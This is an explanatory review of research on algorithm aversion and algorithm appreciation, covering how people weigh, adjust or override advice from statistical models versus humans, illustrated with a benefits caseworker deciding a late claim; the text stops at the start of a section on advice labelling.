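# Algorithm Aversion and Algorithm Appreciation: When People Discount Machine Advice and When They Defer to It

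## What is measured when people take or refuse an algorithm's advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose an algorithm less often, or give it less weight, than a human source that is no more accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when people believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Psychologists have found both. In this literature, an "algorithm" is any fixed procedure that turns information into a prediction or recommendation, from a formula on paper to a trained neural network.

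Suppose a benefits office receives a claim nine days after the deadline. The office's written rule requires staff to refuse late claims. The office also uses a model, which a contractor trained on several years of past decisions, and it outputs a recommendation to grant this claim. The caseworker has read the claimant's letter and has her own view.

The deadline is an explicit rule, an instruction written in advance that she can read and apply. The contractor's system is a learned model, which bases its recommendations on patterns in data that nobody can reduce to a short list of instructions. Her own judgment, which many authors call intuition, is the conclusion she reaches, or would reach, without either. She is also the overseer, the person who makes the final decision after a rule, a model or both have produced a recommendation. An override is a decision of hers that departs from a recommendation.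 She has to make one here, because granting the claim overrides the rule and refusing it overrides the model.

Most experiments do not compare a rule with a model in this way. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. A footnote defines an algorithm as any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, which covers both statistical models and decision rules. That suited their purpose, since either one replaces the forecaster's own judgment, but it merges two of the caseworker's three options. The definition also fits her deadline badly, because a deadline is a requirement set by someone with authority, not a forecast. Evidence about how people treat forecasting formulas therefore applies to it only by analogy.

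The algorithms in these experiments can be very simple. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than when the same advice was labeled as coming from a person. The algorithm in their first experiment was an average of other people's guesses.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

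Researchers studied the accuracy of human and algorithmic predictions before they studied people's preferences between them. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well trained professionals and formulas predicted what people would go on to do. Grove and Meehl gave the usual definitions of the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). In the clinical method, a person considers the information informally, perhaps discusses it at a case conference, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the conclusion. Both methods start from the same data, which may include human impressions such as an interviewer's ratings. The comparison is therefore between ways of combining information,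 and a formula that predicts more accurately can still depend on people to gather and score its inputs.

Meehl reviewed about twenty comparative studies, on matters that included academic performance and parole violations. The formulas did better overall, and Grove and Meehl, drawing on a far larger set of studies, found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior to the human judges. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania used the clinical method in parole decisions. Prisoners with maximum terms of two years or longer came up for parole at the halfway point. Correctional staff wrote a summary recommendation, a case analyst reviewed it, and the file then went to an interviewer. Each of these people combined the facts in their own head and passed on a conclusion.

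According to Dietvorst and colleagues, another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed in 1979 that human experts did worse than simple linear models at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting which graduate students would succeed. A simple linear model is a weighted sum of a few variables. It falls between the caseworker's rule and her model because its weights can come from data, as a learned model's do, yet a clerk could print it on a card and apply it with a pencil. Much of the early evidence for "algorithms" concerns formulas that an overseer could have read if someone had shown them to her.

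In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others the two methods were about equally accurate, and clear wins for the human judges were uncommon. The average shows that the mechanical method is the safer choice across many tasks, but not whether it is more accurate than a particular person at her own work.

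Logg and colleagues trace the idea that people distrust algorithms to Meehl's report that clinicians were sceptical of his findings. Other scholars added similar anecdotes, and the idea was widely accepted decades before anyone tested it.

Some of the resistance rested on an argument by the personality psychologist Gordon Allport, which Meehl took seriously enough to quote in his book. Allport held that each case is unique and that class frequencies do not transfer to individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, it is a fallacy to conclude that *this* delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. The argument has force as a point about what a probability means for one person, but it is weaker as advice to a parole board. A board decides many cases, and unless it can tell who belongs to the 20% who will not offend again, it makes the fewest mistakes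 by predicting a new offence every time. The case for relying on a human judge therefore depends on whether the judge knows something about the individual that the formula leaves out.

Meehl agreed that this can happen, and his example gave the field the standard term "broken-leg case". Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account. The observer should override the formula. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare, decisive fact missing from the rule or model justifies an override. According to *Paul Meehl*, an encyclopedia article on his work, the broken leg is decisive because observers can establish it with near certainty and it correlates very strongly with staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals seldom have information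 of that quality, and so can seldom justify setting aside a valid statistical prediction.

In the benefits office, the same test applies to the rule and to the model. If the caseworker learns that the claimant was unconscious in hospital during the week of the deadline, that fact may be a "broken leg" that counts against the rule. If she discovers that the office already paid this claim under another reference number, that is a broken leg that counts against the model. A feeling that the letter is sincere is probably not one, because she cannot verify it and does not know how often sincere letters accompany valid claims.

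### How accurate the machines are now

Meehl's formulas used information that somebody had already collected, whereas current systems also decide what to collect. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper from Microsoft, introduced a benchmark built on 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or system being evaluated chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases findings on request.

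Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models to work through such cases. Its latest results appeared in *Science* alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 hard cases, while physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they might consult in a hospital, and the simulation did not cover treatment or patient outcomes. Even so, the gap is far wider than the 10% that Grove and colleagues found.

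In forecasting, the human benchmark is higher, and machines have only just reached it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different set of questions and a comparison with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records.

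The individual scores are less even. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and when Wilson pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the pooled team trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. An overseer who hears that AI now forecasts as well as experts is hearing about the best systems, and the contractor's model in the benefits office may be nothing like them. Unless someone has checked that model's recommendations against outcomes, she has no measure of its accuracy.

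### Choosing, adjusting and overriding

Researchers have three main ways of measuring how much people use advice, and the same person can appear to resist advice on one measure and follow it on another.

The simplest measure is a choice between sources. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, and learned that analysts had built a statistical model to predict the same thing. Before making ten paid predictions, they chose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for all ten. Each estimate within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. Researchers record the share of participants who pick the model. The choice has real stakes and gives a clear answer, but it rules out compromise. It also usually sets the algorithm against the participant's own judgment, so a low share can mean distrust of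 machines or simply confidence in oneself.

Weight on advice allows for compromise. It comes from a design known as the judge-advisor system, which Logg and colleagues credit to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight is the distance she moved divided by the distance she could have moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

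In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds. A participant who first guesses 150 and settles on 156 after seeing the advice has moved 6 of a possible 13 pounds, so her weight on advice is 6/13, or about 0.46. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 150 and 1 if she had adopted 163. Some people overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives values above 1 or below 0; Logg and colleagues reset these to 1 and 0. The measure is unreliable when the first guess is close to the advice. For someone who starts at 162, moving up one pound counts as complete adoption, and for someone who starts at 163, the fraction is undefined.

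The design lets researchers hold the advice constant and change only its label. If people move further towards 163 when they think it came from an algorithm, better advice cannot be the reason, because the number was the same. This avoids a problem in many older comparisons, which set a computer's recommendation against that of a doctor whose accuracy nobody had established.

Measures of choice and weight can give different results even for one person on one task. Suppose someone would put a weight of 0.4 on an algorithm's estimate and 0.3 on another person's. She shows algorithm appreciation by the label comparison. But if she has to choose between the algorithm's estimate and her own, she may well keep her own every time, which looks like aversion. Logg and colleagues offer a psychological reason for this difference, citing evidence that people are attached to their intuitions and will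 act on them even while conceding that another answer is more likely to be right.

The third measure, the override rate, is the share of recommendations that the overseer rejects. Hospitals, courts and agencies can compute it from their own records more easily than the other measures. It suits decisions such as whether to grant or refuse, where there is no midpoint to move to, but it does not include the overseer's first estimate. For example, a caseworker might receive 100 recommendations, 80 of which she would have agreed with anyway, and override 10. Her override rate is 10%, but she kept to her own view in half of the 20 cases where she disagreed. A colleague who would have disagreed with only 10 and overrode all 10 has the same rate, but kept to their own view every time they disagreed.

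A low override rate may also conceal automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong output or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both look like agreement in the records. When a rule and a model conflict, the rate also depends on whether the office logs departures from the rule or from the model. If the caseworker follows the model and grants the late claim, the decision counts as an override only if the office logs departures from the rule.

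### How much weight advice deserves

None of these measures alone shows whether people took too much advice or too little. Judging that requires a standard, and an exact one exists for numerical estimates.

Let s be the standard deviation of a person's own errors, a the standard deviation of the advisor's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. Assume that both sources are unbiased, so that neither runs too high or too low on average. If the person puts a weight w on the advice, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the advisor's. The variance of that final error is

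(1 − w)²·s² + w²·a² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·s·a

Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the weight with the smallest expected squared error:

w* = (s² − r·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·r·s·a)

When the advisor is exactly as accurate as the person, s equals a and the formula reduces to one half for any correlation short of a perfect one. This is the familiar recommendation to average one's own estimate with that of a single, randomly chosen other person. Logg and colleagues report that in earlier research on human advice, people typically moved only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

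An algorithm is seldom exactly as accurate as the person it advises, so the best weight to put on its advice is seldom one half. Suppose the participant's errors have a standard deviation of 10 pounds and correlate at 0.3 with the advisor's. If the standard deviation of the advisor's errors is 6, the best weight is (100 − 18) / (100 + 36 − 36), or 0.82. If it is 15, the best weight is (100 − 45) / (100 + 225 − 90), or about 0.23. The participant who moved from 150 to 156 put a weight of 0.46 on the advice, and the table shows how that affects the typical size of her error.

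| Advisor's error (standard deviation, pounds) | Best weight on advice | Her error at the best weight | Her error at a weight of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

With the accurate advisor, she shows under-reliance, which means following advice less than its accuracy warrants. She would have done better to adopt 163 outright, for an error of 6. With the poor advisor, the same movement is over-reliance, which means following advice more than its accuracy warrants, and it leaves her about as accurate as if she had ignored the advice. An experimenter who saw only the 0.46 could not tell whether she had relied on the advice too little or too much.

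The correlation between their errors matters as much as their accuracy. If the good advisor's errors are still 6 against her 10, but the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the best weight on the advice is exactly 1. Her own estimate then adds nothing, because her errors repeat the advisor's with further noise on top. A caseworker who reads the same file that the model takes as input may have almost as little to add. One who has telephoned the claimant has information the model lacks, so her view deserves some weight even if she is less accurate. For the same reason, the diagnostic scores above are not enough to determine how far a physician should defer to MAI-DxO. They show how often each was right, but not whether they go wrong on the same patients.

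Bias also changes the best weight to put on advice. If the advice is too high or too low by an average of b, and the person neither knows this nor corrects for it, the denominator also includes b². For the good advisor at the original correlation of 0.3, a bias of 10 pounds cuts the best weight from 0.82 to 0.41. The contractor trained the office's model on past decisions, so if past staff were too generous or too strict, the model will tend to reproduce the error, even if its recommendations look consistent.

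Aversion and appreciation describe how much weight people give an algorithm's advice compared with the same advice from a person, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe how that weight compares with the one that would make their final estimates most accurate. Someone who gives a weight of 0.46 to an algorithm's estimate and 0.30 to the same estimate from a person shows algorithm appreciation, but she still under-relies on the algorithm if the most accurate weight is 0.82.

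All of this requires a true value to score the estimates against. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. The late claim has a true value only after somebody decides what counts as a correct decision. If it means applying the deadline, the rule is never wrong, and the model is wrong whenever its output favours a late claimant. If it means paying people who are entitled to the money, the rule will sometimes be wrong, and the office could measure how often.

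## The view that people drop an algorithm once they see it err

People in a forecasting experiment, unlike those in the benefits office, can learn the right answer a few seconds after giving their own. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues used this to study how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. They argue that many people will use an algorithm whose forecasts they haven't seen, but that seeing its forecasts, some of which will be bad, makes them more likely to choose a person instead, even one who makes larger mistakes. Logg and colleagues note that other researchers have cited the paper as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general, which it did not study.

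### What participants saw and what they chose

In Study 1, people predicted how well business students had done on their MBA course, using details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. The model used the same information. The researchers split the participants at random into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the results. A third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose between the model's forecasts and their own for ten paid predictions.

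The other four studies varied this design.

| Study | Participants | Task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361, laboratory | MBA students | Model or oneself |
| 2 | 206, laboratory | MBA students; everyone saw both forecasters | Model or oneself |
| 3a | 410, online | Airline passengers | Model or oneself |
| 3b | 1,036, online | Airline passengers | Model or oneself |
| 4 | 354, laboratory | MBA students | Model or a participant from Study 1 |

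In the airline task, people estimated a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by the number of passengers who flew from it in 2011. They had facts such as the state's population rank and number of major airports. They practised on ten states and then made one paid forecast.

The model was more accurate than the participants in every study. On the MBA task its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at .53 and the participants' at .16, and on the airline task the correlations were .92 and .69. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the MBA task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. Choosing badly cost little, however. In Study 1 the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants' own $1.38. The model also did not look impressive in the practice rounds of Study 1, where it missed by about 23 percentiles on average and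 the participants missed by about 27.

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human's forecasts had no comparable effect. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and for 83% of them the model had the smaller average error in the forecasts they saw. They were still among the people least likely to choose it.

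The result was weakest in Study 3a. People who had seen both forecasters chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform (p = .030), but the difference was not significant among those who had seen the model win (p = .111). Dietvorst and colleagues report that they had found weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated the study with a much larger sample as Study 3b. There, the difference was significant even among people who had seen the model win (p = .002).

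The effect was also modest. Estimated roughly from the published test statistics, the correlation between having seen both forecasters and rejecting the model was about .38 in Study 1 and .23 in Study 4, but only .12 and .15 in the two airline studies, where the model's lead was much larger. The tasks and participants also differed, so the size of the lead may not be the reason. But *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper on the limits of the effect, also suggests that the size of the lead matters. In its experiments, participants learned how large a forecaster's previous error had been, and the aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's larger.

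"Abandoning" the algorithm is therefore too strong a word for some of these results. In Study 3b, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 55% of those who had watched it still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

### What happens to confidence

Dietvorst and colleagues explain the change in choices by arguing that a model's mistake lowers people's confidence in the model more than a larger human mistake lowers their confidence in the human. They base this on confidence ratings from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

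| Confidence in | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw model's forecasts | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, Study 1 | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Oneself, Study 1 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Model, Study 3b | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| Oneself, Study 3b | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

Seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it significantly in all four studies that tested this, although the drop was slight in Study 3a. Seeing the human perform lowered their confidence in the human significantly only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant.

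In Study 1, people who had seen the model err were about as confident in the model as in themselves, and most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human. Apparently, most people will choose a model only if they think it is better than the person. In Study 3b, people remained more confident in the model even after seeing it perform, which fits the smaller effect on choice.

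Part of the fall may have come from people correcting unrealistic expectations. Study 3b also asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right. People who had seen neither perform expected the model to get about 30 right and themselves 17, while the true figures were 6 and 2. Those who had watched the model expected it to get 15, and those who had watched themselves expected to get 8. Both expectations fell by about half, so by this measure people responded to human errors in the same proportion as to the model's. The drop was larger for the model because they had expected more of it. The confidence ratings do show an asymmetry, but something other than an aversion specific to machines could explain it.

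### Why a less accurate person can look like the better bet

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed instead that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 20 and being off by 22. Someone who feels this way will accept some very bad forecasts in exchange for a better chance of a perfect one. This explanation does not require people to misjudge whether the human or the algorithm is more accurate.

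Suppose the benefits office forecasts how many claims will arrive each week. A model misses by 9 claims every week, while a manager is exactly right in half the weeks and misses by 20 in the other half. Which is better depends on how much worse a large miss is than a small one.

| Penalty for a miss | Model's average penalty | Manager's average penalty | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the miss | 81 | 200 | Model |
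| Size of the miss | 9 | 10 | Model |
| Square root of the miss | 3.0 | 2.2 | Manager |

Statisticians usually use one of the first two penalties. The square root is a simple example of diminishing sensitivity, because increasing an error from 0 to 2 adds 1.41 to the penalty, while increasing it from 20 to 22 adds only 0.22. Under the square-root penalty, the manager's perfect weeks more than make up for the terrible ones.

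If the number of claims followed a fixed formula, the best model would be right every week, and the manager could not beat it under any of the three penalties. The best model misses only when chance affects the outcome, and then someone might beat it by luck. Dietvorst and Bharti's theory therefore predicts that people will resist algorithms most where outcomes are hardest to predict.

Their nine studies, with 4,820 participants, supported this. Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, describes several of them. When two models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to miss badly. In other studies, the researchers varied how much chance affected the outcome and let people choose between their own predictions and an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. More uncertainty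 lowers every forecaster's chance of a perfect answer, but it made participants more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

Dietvorst (2025) extended the idea to people's own forecasts in 16 further studies, reported in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*. His example is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with higher numbers more likely. The best guess for keeping squared errors small is its average output, 3.2, but the guess most likely to be exactly right is its most common output, 5. Participants tended to predict the most common value.

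If this account is correct, improving algorithms' accuracy will not be enough to persuade people to use them. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that adoption in uncertain fields is "not a case of waiting until technology improves". Even the best possible algorithm will often err where chance limits accuracy.

This account does not explain all of the 2015 results. In Study 3b, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, yet people who had watched the model perform were still less likely to choose it than people who had not. A preference for perfect answers would have been a reason to choose the model. Diminishing sensitivity and the loss of confidence after an error therefore seem to be independent reasons for rejecting an algorithm.

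Diminishing sensitivity also explains little about a single late claim, because the caseworker either grants or refuses it and cannot be nearly right. It could matter more if she were setting an amount of money. It gives one reason to expect people to view a fixed rule and a learned model differently. Dietvorst suggested to Chicago Booth that people may think a machine-learning system is more likely to be near perfect than an algorithm that never changes, even if the two have identical records, but he had not tested this. If he is right, a caseworker might have more hope for the contractor's model than for a formula that the office never updates.

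### Other reasons for refusing an algorithm

Some participants in the 2015 studies refused the model without ever seeing it err, and others kept using it after its mistakes, so observed error cannot be the only cause of aversion. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, collected the causes that other researchers have proposed. Their abstract names five:

- a desire to make one's own choices;
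- a moral or emotional objection to judgment by algorithm;
- a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm does not;
- ignorance of why algorithms perform well;
- greater forgiveness of human mistakes than of algorithmic ones.

The body of the article adds several more causes, including attachment to the status quo, conformity with what others do, and discomfort with new technology. The article is a review for lawyers and policymakers and does not estimate how much each cause contributes. The list is still useful because each cause calls for a different remedy. Publishing a model's accuracy might persuade someone who does not know how well it performs, but it will do less for a person who enjoys planning her own holiday, or for an experienced cardiologist who would have to admit that a formula matches her skill. Some causes can also work in reverse. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that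 people who find a decision stressful may welcome an algorithm because it spares them from choosing.

They suggest that people may forgive human experts partly because they will keep needing them, an explanation that does not depend on any special feeling about machines. A patient whose doctor has made a wrong diagnosis will fall ill again and still need a doctor. The same reasoning could apply to the office's deadline. If the deadline produces a harsh refusal on Monday, staff still have to apply it on Tuesday, whereas they may be free to stop consulting the contractor's model. In that case the model would lose more influence than the deadline after an equally bad result, whatever the staff thought of either.

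### Letting people adjust the model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly as a remedy. Most of their participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Before these participants chose whether to use the model, the researchers told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Others could adjust the model's forecasts within a limit if they chose it.

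| Task and participants | Permitted changes | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory (288) | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online (1,040) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 5 ranks on every forecast | 75% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 77% |
| Test scores, online (816) | None | 47% |
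| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% |

The size of the permitted change made almost no difference. A change of two percentiles cannot do much to correct a model that misses by 17.5, so participants with that limit are unlikely to have chosen the model because they expected to fix its mistakes. They seem to have wanted some say in the result. Participants also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved them by about 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

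In both test-score experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used it. The type of limit mattered more in the airline task. Participants who could replace ten forecasts chose the model as often as those who could adjust every forecast by up to five ranks. But they were no more accurate than those who could change nothing, as some who could replace forecasts made large changes that cancelled the benefit of using the model.

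A further experiment, with 818 people, tested how they reacted to errors. For ten forecasts, some participants had to accept the model's figures, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and others could use them as freely as they liked. They then learned their average error. Only those who had to accept the model's figures became significantly less satisfied with the method and less confident in it, even though their errors were slightly smaller than everyone else's. When participants chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to make adjustments relied on the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not.

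In that second round, people who adjusted the model within the limit missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the 18.2 for people who relied on it completely. Those who used it freely missed by 20.3, and those who used only their own judgment missed by 24.5. Errors were larger in the groups that moved further from the model, but participants had picked their own method, so careless forecasters may have been more common in some groups than others. Dietvorst and colleagues concede that people often make a model's forecasts worse when they change them, but argue that this may be worth accepting if people would otherwise not use the model.

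This remedy is hard to apply to the caseworker's decisions, because she cannot move a refusal two percentiles towards a grant. The nearest equivalent is letting her completely override some of the model's recommendations. In the experiments, that option was as popular as small adjustments but did not reliably improve accuracy, though the participants had no information that the model lacked. The 2018 paper cites a study of supply-chain companies in which experts reduced an algorithm's forecasting errors when they made large changes to its forecasts, but not when they made small ones. That fits Meehl's broken-leg case. A caseworker who has learned that the claimant was in hospital needs to be able to override the recommendation completely, which a tight limit on adjustments would prevent.

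### Do people punish a machine's mistake more than a person's?

The 2015 studies compared a model with a person, usually the participant, and the two made different mistakes. A better-controlled test gives everyone the same advice, including the same bad advice, and varies only whether it comes from a person or an algorithm.

Researchers on automation had compared human and machine aids before Dietvorst and colleagues began. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 275 students decided whether an image contained a target, with help from either a human or an automated aid. Prahl (2018) reviews this work and several later studies in *Mortal Versus Machine*, and reports that people reduce their use of an automated advisor far more than their use of a human who makes the same mistake. The usual explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly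 perfect at some tasks but expect humans to slip occasionally, so the same error surprises them more when a machine makes it.

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) reports one of the most direct tests. As ProcessOnline's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* describes it, participants completed 14 trials with advice from either an advanced computer system or a person experienced in managing operating rooms, and the advice on the seventh trial was bad. Overall, participants did not use the human's advice more than the computer's. After the bad advice, however, they rapidly stopped using the computer's recommendations, while the human advisor lost much less influence. This supports the narrow form of the 2015 view, that people react more sharply to a machine's mistake than to a human's but have no general dislike of machine advice.

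Prahl found in his dissertation that the reaction also depends on who gave advice before. He replaced the advisor halfway through 20 forecasting trials. After bad advice, people used an automated advisor less and rated the quality of its advice lower if it had replaced a human rather than another machine. Staff may therefore lose patience with a model sooner when it replaces an experienced colleague than when it replaces old software.

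Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), did not find that people react more sharply to an algorithm's error than to an expert's. Their participants managed flood protection for a city and forecast the level of a river over ten rounds. In each round they made a forecast, saw advice, revised their forecast and then learned the true level. Everyone received the same advice, attributed to either "an algorithm" or "an expert". The advice was very bad in the first round, when following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, and good in the rounds after that.

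Between the first and second rounds, the weight people put on advice changed by about the same amount in both groups (the estimated difference was 0.007). Between the second and tenth rounds, weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than weight on the expert's. So people treated the two mistakes alike at first, but a good record afterwards increased their reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert.

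This is weak evidence against the asymmetry because the analysis included only 87 people. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.26 to 0.28 for the immediate difference, which is wide given that the average weight on advice in the whole experiment was about 0.36. The interval is consistent with a large extra penalty for either the algorithm or the expert.

The design may also explain why the result differs from Prahl and Van Swol's. Their participants had received six rounds of advice before the mistake, enough time to form an impression of the advisor. In the flood task the mistake came first, when participants had little trust to lose. The screen also showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave people a reason to treat one very bad forecast as an exception. Before the task began, participants expected no more from the algorithm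 than from the expert. If people judge algorithms more harshly for mistakes because they expect more of them, equal expectations should produce equal reactions, which is what Leffrang and colleagues observed. One small experiment cannot establish this, but it fits the inflated expectations in Study 3b.

Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, note that few experiments have repeated the 2015 paper's design, in which people gain experience with an algorithm before deciding whether to use it. They cite a similar 2022 study of financial forecasts by Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, in which people's reliance on an algorithm fell faster after errors than their reliance on a human did. They also list a larger number of studies in which people relied on algorithms more as they saw accurate predictions. These findings are compatible, because people can react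 more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a human's and still return to the machine if it is usually right.

People who have stopped following an algorithm altogether may not return to it. In Gill and colleagues' experiment, people played many rounds of rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm that recommended moves. Early errors made them less likely to follow its advice, and early successes made them more likely to. When players accepted a recommendation, its outcome influenced whether they followed the next one, but players who rejected a recommendation tended to reject the next one too. They could see what would have happened if they had followed the advice, so they had the information to change their minds. The experiment had no human advisor, so it cannot show whether people would have responded differently to a person's advice.

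*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people had to detect a signal with or without a diagnostic aid. People used the aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. This gives some reason to doubt that visible mistakes are the main obstacle, because if they were, people should accept better machines more readily. The result need not mean that people trusted the better aids less. As an aid improves, the ideal amount of reliance rises, and people who raise their reliance only a little will fall further short of it.

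### Machines that learn, and mistakes nobody notices

In the 2015 studies, participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, while people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If participants forgive people more readily because they expect people to learn, an algorithm that visibly improves should recover some of the trust it loses. Berger and colleagues tested this idea in 2021 and, according to Leffrang and colleagues, found that participants relied more on an algorithm's advice when they watched it learn and improve over time.

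The caseworker's model and her rule differ in this respect. The contractor can retrain the model after a run of bad recommendations and tell staff it has done so, but the deadline will produce the same result in the same circumstances until someone with authority rewrites it. On this evidence, errors should do less lasting damage to trust in a model that staff can see improving than to trust in a fixed formula. Errors may affect trust in a written rule differently, since people may not expect a rule to learn.

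All of these reactions depend on people noticing the error. In an experiment that Dijkstra published in 1999, nearly 80% of participants agreed with incorrect advice from a computer system on criminal law. Leffrang and colleagues cite the result as a warning against following algorithms blindly. The experiment measured agreement with wrong advice, not whether people return to an advisor after learning that its advice was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues showed their participants the true result after every practice forecast in the 2015 studies, but a person reading legal advice has to find the mistake herself.

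The caseworker's position is closer to that of Dijkstra's participants. She may never learn whether a grant was correct, and what she does learn will depend on what people challenge, which is mostly refusals. If the deadline rule produces most of the refusals and the model recommends most of the grants, she will hear more about the rule's mistakes than the model's, even if the model makes just as many. An audit that looked only for improper payments would instead show her more of the model's mistakes.

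How people understand a recommendation also affects what they do when it seems to fail. In Lee and Sinchaisri, *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, players managed a virtual kitchen and received a tip that an algorithm had derived from earlier games. It told them to have the server cook twice, which was correct but looked wrong because the server was slow at cooking. In the original experiment, 24% to 48% of players followed this tip, while 83% to 88% followed a more intuitive but less effective tip from other players. The two tips gave different advice, so the gap does not show that people distrusted the algorithm itself.

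The players' comments are more informative. One tried the tip once, got a poor result and ignored it in every later round. Another wrote "I thought of it as a rule and not a tip", although the game had not presented it as a rule, and followed it in all four rounds, finishing three of them in the shortest possible time. In a follow-up study, Lee and Sinchaisri found that people who like structure and rules were more likely to follow the tips. At least some of these players could keep following a recommendation they took to be a rule after a bad result that would have led others to drop it.

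## The view that people give machine advice more weight than human advice

Logg and colleagues argue that people who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to give its advice more weight than they would give the same advice from another person. Their evidence is a series of experiments in which everyone received identical advice and only the description of its source changed.

### The same advice from two sources

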